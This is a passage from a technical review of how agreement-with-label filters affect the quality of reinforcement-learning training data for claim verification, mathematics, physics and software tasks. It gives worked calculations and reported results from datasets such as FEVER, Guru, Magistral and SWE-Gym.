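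The filter may explain part of that gap. It removed the 253 items for which no attempt had matched the label, and 153 of these concern three of the 17 statements. On those three, the copy trained on all labels leads by 21 points, compared with 8 on the other 14. If its lead on those three had been as small as on the rest, the overall gap would have been about 7.5 points instead of 9.9. Another 1.4 points or so come from long answers that the scoring program could not read.

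Nobody checked whether the 253 labels were wrong. However, the copy trained on all labels matched 87% of the test labels for the three difficult statements, which would be hard if most labels for those statements were errors. The annotators may instead have followed a convention that other models do not reproduce, as with the Illinois claim.

The filter also removed items unevenly, dropping 6.6% of the "not mentioned" items, 2.4% of the contradictions and 1.4% of the entailments. Veri-R1's filter may also have removed NOT ENOUGH INFO claims disproportionately, and a single attempt per claim would have made this imbalance larger.

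### Annotators record only some of the evidence

The contract study gives good reasons to check evidence, but the recorded evidence is often incomplete even when the label is correct.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) checked the evidence annotations in *FEVER*, their dataset of 185,445 claims. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia, without a time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against the experts' selection, 95.4% of the sentences the regular annotators recorded were valid (precision), but they found only 72.4% of the valid sentences (recall).

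When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 items themselves, they found only four wrong labels. Most of the faulty items had the right label but insufficient evidence. An exact-match filter on such data will therefore reject many items because of the recorded evidence and few because of the label.

One claim is "Akshay Kumar is an actor." An expert added 34 sentences to the recorded evidence, most of them about his films, including one about his role in the 2000 comedy *Hera Pheri*. Suppose the record contains only a sentence that calls him an actor, and the filtering model answers SUPPORT and cites the sentence about *Hera Pheri*. The filter discards the claim, even though the label is right and the citation is valid. It would also discard it if the model cited both sentences.

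Missing evidence can make the label wrong too, because NOT ENOUGH INFO means only that the annotators found no evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition on FEVER, after which volunteers reviewed evidence that the competing programs had returned for 618 claims. At least one program had failed on each claim, and the organisers favoured claims on which many had failed. The volunteers found 308 new sets of valid evidence for supported and refuted claims, and only three such claims with a wrong label. But the new evidence also supported or refuted 87 claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. Nearly all the wrong labels in this sample of mismatches were therefore due to evidence that the annotators had missed.

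Exact matching is still defensible when the training reward also compares citations with the recorded evidence, as Veri-R1's does. If a claim has 34 valid evidence sentences missing from the record, that reward would penalise the model for citing them, and dropping the claim avoids this. The alternative is to add the missing sentences to the record. Deng and colleagues trained a Llama model on FEVER twice, once with the recorded evidence and once after adding sentences that at least two of three other models had picked. On SciFact, which was not in the training data, the second version cited 75% of the recorded evidence and the first cited 43%. Their label accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% and 90%. Training on incomplete evidence had apparently taught the first version to cite too little.

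### Looser rules for matching evidence

A developer can keep the evidence check but require a less exact match. For example, another FEVER claim says that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires two evidence sentences. Sentence A places the riots in Los Angeles County, and sentence B identifies that county as the most populous. The table shows what four rules would do with five answers that all have the right label. Overlap follows the formula in Veri-R1's reward.

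| Model cites | Overlap | Exact match | All recorded evidence, extras allowed | At least one recorded sentence | Overlap of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| A, B and one irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | discard | keep | keep | keep |
| A, B and eight irrelevant sentences | 0.2 | discard | keep | keep | discard |
| A only | 0.5 | discard | discard | keep | keep |
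| A and an unrecorded sentence with the same fact as B | 0.33 | discard | discard | keep | discard |

The second rule is the main scoring rule for FEVER. Where the record contains several alternative sets of evidence, one complete set is enough. The rule matters for FEVER because its claims have about two such sets on average, according to *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), whereas HoVer's have only one. An exact match against all the sets together would require a model to cite every alternative.

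The weakness of this rule is that citing more sentences never lowers a program's score. In the FEVER competition, the second- and third-placed programs found over 80% of the evidence, but fewer than a quarter of the sentences they cited were in the record. The program with the most precise citations, at 92%, came fourth. Limiting the number of citations, as FEVEROUS does, reduces this problem.

An overlap threshold penalises surplus citations, but in the last two rows it keeps the answer that leaves half the claim unchecked and discards the one with a complete and valid justification. Requiring at least one recorded sentence keeps both, though this rule may remove little in practice. On supported and refuted FEVER claims, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched 87.2% of labels, and 82.0% if it also had to cite at least one recorded sentence.

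None of the four rules would accept the *Hera Pheri* sentence on its own. Accepting it requires comparing what the sentences mean. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) describes a score for unannotated documents in a competition on climate claims. The score combines a document's similarity to the closest recorded one with a second model's estimate of how well the document supports the label. A filter could do the same for items where only the evidence differs, but it would then rely on another model's judgement.

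For most filters, requiring full evidence coverage while capping extra citations seems the best starting point. Veri-R1's own reward is already close to this, since it reduces an answer's score only slightly for a few irrelevant citations, whereas the filter would discard the claim.

Automatic checks can also turn a model's slip into a mismatch with the label. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a program replace a model's verdict with "not enough information" if the model's own assessment of the passages did not support it. For one claim about Labor Day, the model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted the claim but wrote "supported" in the answer field, so the program replaced the verdict. In their main test, 34 claims labelled supported or refuted ended up as "not enough information". The model had received complete evidence for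 33 of them, and in 18 of those the program had replaced a definite verdict. An agreement filter would have counted each of these as a disagreement with the label.

### DecomposeRL: dropping the confident matches

The rules so far all favour items that the filtering model gets right. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) deliberately removed many such items. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to split a claim into smaller questions, answer each from a given document and then choose SUPPORTED or REFUTED. Training took a lot of compute because another model had to grade the questions in every rollout, so they reduced a large pool of claims to a small set in several stages.

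| Stage | Claims left |
|---|---|
| Training claims from 14 datasets | 155,506 |
| Rules on evidence length, shared wording and number of names | about 76,000 |
| Difficulty band | 24,355 |
| Removal of near-duplicates, overlap with test sets and claims that need only one question | 17,328 |
| Selection of 5,000 varied claims, plus 464 with long evidence | 5,464 |

For the difficulty band, they used MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents. It estimates the probability that a document supports a claim, and from this they calculated the probability that the recorded label was correct. They kept claims where this was between 0.3 and 0.8. They write that this kept 52,000 claims, or 68.1% of the previous stage, but their table shows 24,355 claims after the band. These figures are consistent only if the 68.1% were removed, so the band kept about 32%.

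The next table compares the band with an agreement filter that uses MiniCheck's more probable answer. The last column is calculated for a pool with 10% wrong labels, assuming that MiniCheck's probabilities are accurate and that the labelling errors are random. If *p* is MiniCheck's probability for the recorded label and *n* is the share of wrong labels, the chance that the label is right is *p*(1 − *n*) / [*p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*n*].

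| Probability for the recorded label | Agreement filter | DecomposeRL | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | keeps | drops as too easy | above 97% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | keeps | keeps | 90% to 97% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | discards | keeps | 79% to 90% |
| Below 0.3 | discards | drops as possibly mislabelled | below 79% |

The band thus excludes the claims with the cleanest labels and keeps harder ones. Roy Dipta and colleagues argue that the model learns nothing from a trivially easy claim, and that such a claim often does not need splitting into questions. The argument about learning is strongest when the reward depends only on the label, because all rollouts for an easy claim then score the same. It is weaker here because several of their seven rewards grade the questions and can differ even when every verdict is right. MiniCheck's uncertainty is also only a rough measure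 of how hard a claim is for Qwen. Some developers of mathematics datasets avoid this problem by measuring the pass rate of the model they are about to train.

At its lower end, the band has the same weakness as an agreement filter. Roy Dipta and colleagues drop claims with a probability below 0.3 as possibly mislabelled, but in the calculation above, nearly four in five labels just below that cut-off are correct, as are half of those at 0.1. They do not report checking any of the dropped labels by hand.

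They also report no training run without the band, so its effect is unknown. The trained model averaged 86.3% on nine test sets, against 83.7% for the untrained one, but that gain reflects the whole method. In the nearest experiment, they replaced the last stage's varied selection with a random one of the same size. The average fell to 84.8%, and accuracy on CoverBench, a set of claims with long evidence, fell from 62.5% to 58.2%. Both selections came from claims that had already passed the band.

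Another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels inside the band did limited damage. They hid 90% of the labels and, for the claims without labels, rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own rollouts. The average fell only to 84.6%. If the model can do almost as well without most of the labels, a modest share of wrong ones probably matters little to the average. The CoverBench results are less reassuring. The score was 60.6% with 90% of the labels hidden but 54.3% with half hidden, a difference that is hard to interpret from single runs.

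### Claims with no single right label

A model may also be unsure because a claim is ambiguous. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned yes-or-no questions from a search engine into nearly 11,000 claims. One claim is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to Wikipedia, the difference is that the sweet kind contains sweet basil. Whether this refutes the claim depends on how strictly one takes "the same".

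Such claims are common among those not written for a dataset. Annotator agreement was 0.36, compared with 0.68 in FEVER, where annotators wrote the claims and the researchers excluded 6.6% as too vague or ambiguous. Most disagreements were about whether a section of an article contained enough evidence. Annotators split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases and between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, but between "supported" and "refuted" in only 6,248. For 15% of the claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK but false in the USA.

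Annotators disagree partly because some cases are ambiguous, not only because they are careless. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports that, in the related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, individual annotators can recognise ambiguity and that it explains much of the variation in their labels. Annotators can also flag claims on which they are likely to disagree. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator had reported being uncertain.

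Datasets often use rules to label such cases, but the rules differ. The FEVEROUS guidelines call for labeling the claim that Shakira is Canadian as REFUTE, while the FEVER guidelines call for NOT ENOUGH INFO. Seo and colleagues suspect that such differences explain why models scored poorly on the ambiguous claims the researchers had set aside.

Removing ambiguous claims makes the labels more consistent, but a verifier trained only on clear cases will tend to be weaker on the kind of claim that people look up. *AmbiFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the claims from search queries, linked the disagreements to features such as underspecified wording. Models trained on ambiguous claims did better on claims with these features than models that were not.

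Few such claims survived DecomposeRL's filtering, though its band might seem to protect them. Of the 4,912 AmbiFC claims in its pool, 303 remained after the rules and the band, and 122 were in the final set. The published counts do not show how many the band removed. Glockner and colleagues got their best results by training a system to predict the distribution of annotators' labels, which needs no single right answer. This requires a dataset that keeps every annotator's label, and many datasets publish only one per claim.

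## Mathematics and physics: keeping the problems a strong model can solve

Mathematics problems are less open to interpretation than claims. Most have one right answer, usually a number or a formula, and a program can compare a model's final answer with the label using very little compute. There is normally no recorded evidence to match, so developers often let the filtering model attempt each problem several times, and then have to decide how many of its answers must match the label for the problem to be kept.

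### One match in many attempts, or a match every time

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 problems, the filtering model solves each of 700 easy problems in 95% of its attempts and each of 200 hard ones in 20%. The other 100 have wrong labels, which the model reproduces in 5% of its attempts. If attempts are independent and the model reproduces a problem's label with probability *p*, a filter that requires at least one match in *k* attempts keeps the problem with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and a filter that requires all *k* to match keeps it with probability *p*^*k*.

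| Matches required | Easy (700) | Hard (200) | Wrong label (100) | Total kept | Wrong labels among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 665 | 40 | 5 | 710 | 0.7% |
| At least 1 of 4 | 700 | 118 | 19 | 837 | 2.2% |
| At least 1 of 16 | 700 | 194 | 56 | 950 | 5.9% |
| All 4 | 570 | 0 | 0 | 570 | 0% |
| At least 3 of 16 | 700 | 130 | 4 | 834 | 0.5% |

Going from one attempt to sixteen keeps nearly all the hard problems but raises the number of wrong labels from 5 to 56. Requiring four matches out of four removes both the wrong labels and the hard problems, and also loses 130 easy problems because the model occasionally slips. The last row, "at least three of sixteen", is the best compromise here. It keeps about as many problems as "at least one of four" with a quarter of the wrong labels, but takes four times as many attempts. It wouldn't help against a wrong label that follows from a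 common misreading. If the model reproduces such a label half the time, "at least three of sixteen" almost always keeps it, while "all four" keeps it 6% of the time.

*Aryabhata 2* reports how many more labels a model matches when given more attempts. For this model, which prepares students for Indian entrance exams, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) filtered 1.36 million questions with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. One attempt matched the label for about 80% of the questions. Four more attempts at the rest added 8 percentage points, and sixteen more at those still unmatched added another 4, with any single match counting. Some of those extra 12 points come from hard questions and some from lucky matches, and Rastogi and colleagues don't report checking which are which. Their data include multiple-choice questions, and a model that guesses evenly among four options will match any label, right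 or wrong, at least once in 68% of cases with four attempts and 99% with sixteen.

Guessing is harder when a question requires a written answer, but a model can still reach the labelled answer without solving the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes 32 questions that one model attempted 32 times each, where every correct final answer it gave rested on invalid reasoning. On the same questions, between 14% and 48% of the correct answers from four leading models of the time also rested on invalid reasoning.

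A problem can also have no matching answers even though the model solved it. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that checking programs sometimes reject a right answer because of its format. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sampled 256 answers to each of 90 competition problems, then corrected the results by hand, removing invalid derivations and restoring valid solutions that the checker had missed. Correcting a million problems this way would not be feasible.

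### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

Guru is a training set of about 92,000 problems in six fields, which Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They let a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, attempt every problem 16 times, and dropped a problem in any of three cases:

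1. The weak model solves it at least 15 times, so it is too easy.
2. The strong model never solves it, so it is probably noisy: ambiguous, mislabelled or unsuitable for training.
3. The weak model solves it more often than the strong one, so it is probably mislabelled.

The third rule, like Land and Bikel's comparison of 114 models, assumes that a stronger model should match a label less often than a weaker one only if the label is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that such reversals typically occur when the weak model consistently gives the labelled answer. They suspect that the weak model memorised the flawed question and answer during earlier training.

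Suppose the weak model reproduces a wrong label 12 times out of 16 and the strong model 3 times. A filter that required only one match from the strong model would keep this problem, as would the second rule, and only the third rule removes it. The problem is worth removing because its label is of the active kind, which rewards a mistake the model already makes. Guru's models start from Qwen2.5, as the weak model did, so they may well have memorised the same mistakes.

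However, the third rule doesn't allow for chance, since it rejects a label even if the weak model matches it nine times and the strong model eight. If both models have a true pass rate of 50% on a correctly labelled problem, the weak one will match the label more often 43% of the time. Requiring the weak model to lead by several matches would avoid most of these false alarms.

The counts cover all the pass-rate rules together, so the number that each rule removed is unknown.

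| Field | Before the pass-rate rules | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 118,200 | 54,400 | 54% |
| Science | 31,700 | 3,600 | 89% |
| All six fields | 209,600 | 91,900 | 56% |

Two extra cut-offs account for some of this. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues also dropped problems that the strong model solved at least 12 times if its lead over the weak model was 6 or less. Most of these problems are sound but easy. In science, they kept a question only if the strong model solved it at least 8 more times than the weak one. They chose this strict cut-off because both the science labels and the model that checks science answers are less reliable. It makes the three general rules redundant, since any question that breaks one of them also fails the cut-off. It also removes hard questions whose labels the strong model reproduced 7 times and the weak model never did, so the 89%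 doesn't estimate how many science labels were wrong.

Unlike most developers, Cheng and colleagues also trained on unfiltered data for comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning for 200 steps on either the full or the filtered set of mathematics problems.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1% | 58.4% |
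| AIME24 (mathematics) | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| MultiHiertt (questions about tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% |

Filtering helped in mathematics and hurt on the easier tests in other fields. Cheng and colleagues attribute both effects to the filtered problems being harder. The experiment can't show how much removing wrong labels contributed, because the same filter also removed the easy problems. The second rule may have contributed little, because the small model mostly won't match the wrong labels that the strong model never matches, so those labels would have little effect on its training anyway. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports the same for software tasks, where dropping never-solved tasks removes only faulty labels that barely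 affect training.

*Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the dataset-ranking platform OpenDataArena, used a similar pair of models in a stricter way. The team collected 11.4 million mathematics problems, then removed duplicates, problems that overlapped with test sets, and unsuitable ones such as proofs and multiple-choice questions, which left 3.3 million. Of these, they kept the 815,300 that Qwen3-8B, answering without extended reasoning, failed in all four of its attempts. They then kept the 459,600 of those (56%) that Qwen3-30B-A3B, with extended reasoning, solved at least once in five attempts.

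The first of these two steps concentrates wrong labels. A small model rarely reproduces a wrong label, so nearly every mislabelled problem counts as a failure. If 5% of the 3.3 million labels were wrong and Qwen3-8B never matched one of them, all 165,000 would reach the second step and make up 20% of the problems there. The second step therefore starts with a much higher share of wrong labels than the original pool, and it uses the most lenient rule, which keeps a problem after a single match.

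The second step discarded 355,700 problems. Under the same assumption, at least 54% of the discarded problems would have been sound if there were 165,000 wrong labels. With twice as many wrong labels, that minimum would be only 7%. It isn't possible to tell from the published counts which figure is more likely.

Many of the labels are also less independent of the models than they seem. Gao and colleagues extracted them from the solutions in the source datasets, and two of the biggest sources, ScaleQuest-Math and OpenMathInstruct-2, consist largely of synthetic data. For that data, the filter probably compares one model's answer with another's.

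Training results support the preference for hard problems. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate solutions to 100,000 problems. It averaged 37.2% on four test sets when the problems were chosen at random and 44.7% when they were ones that Qwen3-8B had failed four times, so any extra label noise did not outweigh the benefit of harder problems. They did not test the second step alone. Their closest experiment compared unchecked written solutions with ones that another model had checked against the label. Checking raised the average on four test sets from 75.0% to 77.0%. Checking agreement with the label therefore helped, but it seems to have helped less than choosing harder problems, although the two experiments used different sets of tests, which limits the comparison.

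### When most attempts agree on another answer

Sampling several attempts per problem also shows whether the model's wrong answers agree with each other. The French company Mistral used this in *Magistral* (2025), its report on its first reasoning models. It began with 699,000 mathematics problems, of which 501,000 were complete and had answers that a program could check. Its older model Mistral Large 2 attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral removed those that the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems and used it only to grade the whole dataset again, with 16 new attempts per problem. It again removed the easiest and the unsolved problems, then removed every problem on which a majority of the attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the label. This left 38,000 problems, or 8% of the 501,000. The report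 doesn't give a separate count of the problems removed by the majority rule.

Mistral sensibly graded the problems twice because, by its account, Mistral Large 2 alone reasoned too weakly and would probably have discarded many hard problems as unsolvable. Whether a problem is "never solved" therefore depends on the model's ability as well as on the problem.

The majority rule relies on the same assumption as self-consistency voting, that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake. As a simple example, a problem might ask how many integers have a square between 10 and 50. The integers are 4, 5, 6, 7 and their negatives, so the label is 8. The model might omit the negatives and answer 4 in 11 of 16 attempts, and answer 8 in the other 5.

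| Label | Answers in 16 attempts | Majority rule | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (right) | 11 × "4", 5 × "8" | removes | keep |
| 8 (right) | 5 × "8", 11 different wrong answers | keeps | keep |
| 4 (wrong) | 11 × "8", 5 × "4" | removes | remove |
| 4 (wrong) | 11 × "4", 5 × "8" | keeps | remove |

The first and third rows both have 5 matches and 11 identical mismatches, so the rule can't distinguish them, but only the third label is wrong. In the last row, the rule keeps a wrong label because of the systematic mistake.

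The first row is also a serious loss for training. With a pass rate of 5 in 16, about 95% of GRPO groups of eight would contain both right and wrong attempts, and training would steer the model away from a mistake it makes most of the time. Because Mistral had already removed the unsolved problems, every problem that the majority rule removes has at least one match and at most seven. The rule therefore removes only problems that are hard but within the model's reach. If most of the removed labels are wrong, the rule helps, because those labels would have rewarded mistakes. If many are right, it removes problems that could have corrected the model's most persistent mistakes.

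Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how often a model's most common answer is wrong, which happens more on harder problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most of the hard science problems it covers. Mistral's grader was stronger relative to its problems than those small models were, but Mistral doesn't report checking the removed labels by hand or training a model without the rule.

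### When one model writes the label and another confirms it

In synthetic datasets, no human has confirmed that the labels are correct. For *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models write physics problems with reference solutions. Each answer is a short Python function, which a program compares with the reference function, usually at five inputs and to within a millionth. After models had rated the quality of each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 had to solve it for the problem to be kept.

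| Set | Matches required from GPT-5 | Problems before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 1 | 1,350 | 1,106 | 82% |
| Medium | 1 of 1 | 1,441 | 1,092 | 76% |
| Hard | At least 1 of 3 | 908 | 631 | 69% |

Woodward and colleagues defend the filter with two arguments. The first is that two frontier models rarely make the same mistake, so a problem on which they agree is probably correct. The second is that a problem GPT-5 can't solve is out of reach for the small models the researchers want to train, so discarding it does no harm.

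The first argument is convincing when the answer is a function, because two wrong formulas are very unlikely to match at five points by chance. But some tasks ask for a yes or no, a category or a single coefficient, and wrong answers to these are much more likely to match. Models that have learned from the same textbooks can also make the same mistake, such as dropping a factor of two. On multiple-choice questions about images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases.

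Even so, shared mistakes could not have done much damage here, because the labels were good before filtering. In an early check, Woodward and colleagues found ambiguities or errors in fewer than 5% of the problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the Easy and Medium sets. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and GPT-5 reproduced 85% of the right ones. Then 0.6% of the remaining labels would be wrong if it also reproduced a tenth of the wrong ones, and 3% if it reproduced half of them.

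That low error rate makes the second argument more important. GPT-5 rejected 244 Easy problems. If at most 5% of the 1,350 had faults, then at most 68 of the rejected problems did, and at least 176 (72%) were sound. The same calculation gives at least 79% for the Medium set. The case for rejecting these problems therefore depends almost entirely on whether small models could have learned from them.

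That seems likely for the Easy set, because GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, and strong models often fail a problem once and solve it the next time. On held-out Easy problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 81.5% of its attempts but solved 95% of the problems at least once in five attempts. If GPT-5 was similarly inconsistent, many of its rejections were due to chance. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 69.5% of its attempts on the same problems, so a single failure by GPT-5 hardly shows that a problem is too hard for small models. Verification cost about $1,000 for 3,699 problems, so a second attempt at the 593 rejected Easy and Medium problems would have cost perhaps $160.

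The argument is stronger for the Hard set. The seven-billion-parameter model that Woodward and colleagues later trained succeeded in only 0.3% of its attempts at the Hard problems that passed the filter, so it would have learned almost nothing from the rejected ones.

The filter also missed a flaw that neither argument covers. Each problem states its conventions, such as the sign of the metric, and in a small number of problems these statements gave away much of the solution. GPT-5 would have solved such problems easily, so requiring it to succeed could not remove them. Woodward and colleagues noticed the flaw only after training. When they corrected the held-out problems, the trained model's score fell from about 60% to 54%.

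They concede that the procedure would compromise a benchmark, since problems that Gemini writes and GPT-5 filters probably favour models from those two families. They say they don't intend the data to be used as a benchmark, and they expect a negligible effect on training other models. This is reasonable for their main comparison, because they test the same model before and after training, and any tilt toward GPT-5 affects both scores. Reinforcement learning on the Easy set raised that model's score from 39.4% to 54.1% on held-out Easy problems, and from 25.7% to 31.4% on TPBench, a private set of human-written physics problems that GPT-5 had not filtered.

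But the held-out synthetic problems were apparently filtered with GPT-5 too, and Woodward and colleagues also use them to compare models from different developers. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B ties with Claude Opus 4.5 on the Easy set, at 81.5%, but trails it by 16 points on TPBench. We would expect this pattern if the filter favoured OpenAI's models. We would also expect it with any easy test, because a weaker model has less room to fall behind, and gpt-oss-20B does trail by 22 points on the Hard set. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

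### Judging the problem instead of solving it

A strong model can also read the problem, label and worked solution and judge whether they are sound. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), a study of how models learn from worked solutions, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for this audit. A problem was kept only if it was well posed, its worked solution had at most minor flaws, and its label was valid, consistent with that solution and in a form the checking program could handle. The audit did not consider whether any model could solve the problem.

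The audit and the removal of duplicates left 3,322 of 5,440 problems from OpenThoughts, a large collection of reasoning problems. The 39% loss includes an unknown number of duplicates, so it is not an error rate. The figures for MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a widely used set of competition problems, are easier to interpret because duplicates were counted separately. The audit removed 62 of 2,304 problems, or 2.7%, and a later search for duplicates removed one more.

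The audited problems also show what a success filter would have discarded. Qiu and Agarwal let three Qwen3 models attempt each of the 2,242 remaining MATH problems 12 times and had two stronger models confirm the failures.

| Model | Audited problems never solved in 12 attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 111 | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 1.6% |

An "at least one of twelve" filter would have discarded all of these problems, although the auditor had found nothing wrong with them. The share is small, and it shrinks as the filtering model gets stronger. But MATH has been public since 2021, and the filter would presumably discard a larger share of newer or harder problems. The discarded problems can also be the ones that matter most. Qiu and Agarwal needed them to test whether a worked solution helps a model with problems it can't solve alone.

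An auditor has an easier task than a solver, since it can follow a solution that it might not have found. This should reduce the bias toward problems the model can already solve, but the auditor may accept a plausible but wrong solution. In another experiment, Qiu and Agarwal showed the three Qwen3 models partial solutions that contained an error, together with a correct worked solution. The models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the errors. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable, but the result shows that a model can miss a wrong step even when it has the correct solution.

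For a small dataset, people can check the labels themselves and use the models' failures only to choose which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. It flagged every question for which at most one model chose the labelled answer, and compared these questions with the original exam papers. Two had wrong answer keys, which were corrected. The others were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

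## Software tasks: the wrong labels that a pass-rate filter leaves in

Programming tasks use hidden tests as labels, and these tests can accept one correct solution and reject another. A model may therefore occasionally solve a task that has faulty tests, and a pass-rate filter like those used in mathematics will keep that task.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Yikai Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) measured how common such tasks are and how they affect training. They filtered with a weak model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was also the model they trained. In Veri-R1, the filtering model was far stronger than the models being trained, and this difference changes some of the conclusions.

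### Hidden tests as labels

Zhang and colleagues examined SWE-Gym, a dataset of 2,438 tasks from public software projects. Each task gives the model a snapshot of a project's code and an issue, which is a user's bug report or request for a change. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch is then checked with hidden tests, which come from the change that the project's developers made to resolve the issue. Some tests must fail before the patch and pass after it, while others check that the patch doesn't break anything that worked before. A patch that passes all the tests gets a reward of 1, and any other patch gets 0.

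Before adding a task, the makers of such a dataset check that the developers' fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them. This proves that a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch earns it or that only correct patches do.

A false negative is a correct patch that the tests reject. In one SWE-Gym task, for example, the test depends on an internal method and an internal flag that the issue doesn't mention. A false positive is a wrong patch that the tests accept. In another task, Qwen's patch passed every test although it ignored one of the function's options.

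Whether a patch counts as a false negative depends on what the model could have known. A test for the exact wording of an error message may help the project by catching accidental changes later, but it is a faulty label if neither the issue nor the code reveals the wording. Zhang and colleagues don't count a test as faulty if the model could have inferred the detail it checks, such as a naming convention, from the project's code.

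### How the audit confirmed an error

The audit looked at individual assertions, the single checks that make up a test. For false negatives it had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged every assertion in the tests that a fix must newly pass. They saw the issue, the tests, the developers' fix and the surrounding code, but not how often Qwen had solved the task.
2. If either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct patch, both wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix in the suspect detail.
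3. They ran the tests on these patches. An error counted only if the suspect assertion rejected a patch that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. If the models disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's patch and they debated once.

The last step covered 374 tasks and cleared 171, so a filter based on initial suspicions would have discarded many sound tasks.

Running the tests proves that they reject a particular patch, but someone has to judge whether that patch is reasonable. Two of the researchers therefore checked 45 suspect assertions without knowing the audit's verdicts. Both agreed with the audit on 33 of them, including all 8 from tasks that Qwen never solved but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. The audit's verdicts are therefore least certain for the sometimes-solved tasks, which matter most for training.

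A passing patch counted as a false positive only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something. The script had to produce the same output for the original code and the developers' fix, but a different output for the patch. This rule misses patches that break nothing but solve only part of the problem.

### Unsolved tasks are often mislabelled

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct patches. In about half of these, the tests checked behaviour that the issue doesn't require. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of the 1,091.

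Qwen had attempted every task eight times. For their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 original tasks, leaving out those that Qwen solved every time.

| Qwen's eight attempts | Tasks | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 77 | 57 | 74% |
| Solved one to seven times | 435 | 85 | 20% |

"Flawed" here excludes tasks that the researchers could repair by adding to the issue text. Counting those tasks raises the shares to 83% and 28%. The contrast also appears in human labels from *PAIChecker* (2026), which examined whether SWE-Gym's issues match their fixes. Those labels cover most of the pool the sample was drawn from, and they mark 61% of the never-solved tasks and 21% of the sometimes-solved ones as faulty. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used a different dataset and also found many more low-quality tasks among those that its model never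 solved.

After the researchers repaired 154 tasks, Qwen succeeded in 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task on average, while its results on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one repaired task, the issue described a library that didn't raise an error when a user removed a permission that doesn't exist. The hidden test also required an exact error message, which the issue didn't give, and Qwen failed all eight times. After the researchers added one sentence with the message, it succeeded seven times out of eight.

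False positives, by contrast, are spread across tasks of every difficulty. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that passed the tests of audited tasks, and 26.1% were demonstrably wrong. The true share could be much higher, because the evidence for another 37.3% was insufficient either way. At each level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were wrong, so a pass rate is almost no help in finding the false positives.

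### Why dropping unsolved tasks changes so little

Dropping the 77 tasks that Qwen never solved looks useful for cleaning the data, since it would remove 57 of the 142 flawed tasks (40%).

The effect on training is much smaller, because GRPO learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ, and a task that the model never solves rarely produces such a group. Zhang and colleagues counted the groups with differing rewards among the 3,840 groups of eight attempts in three training runs on the 512 tasks.

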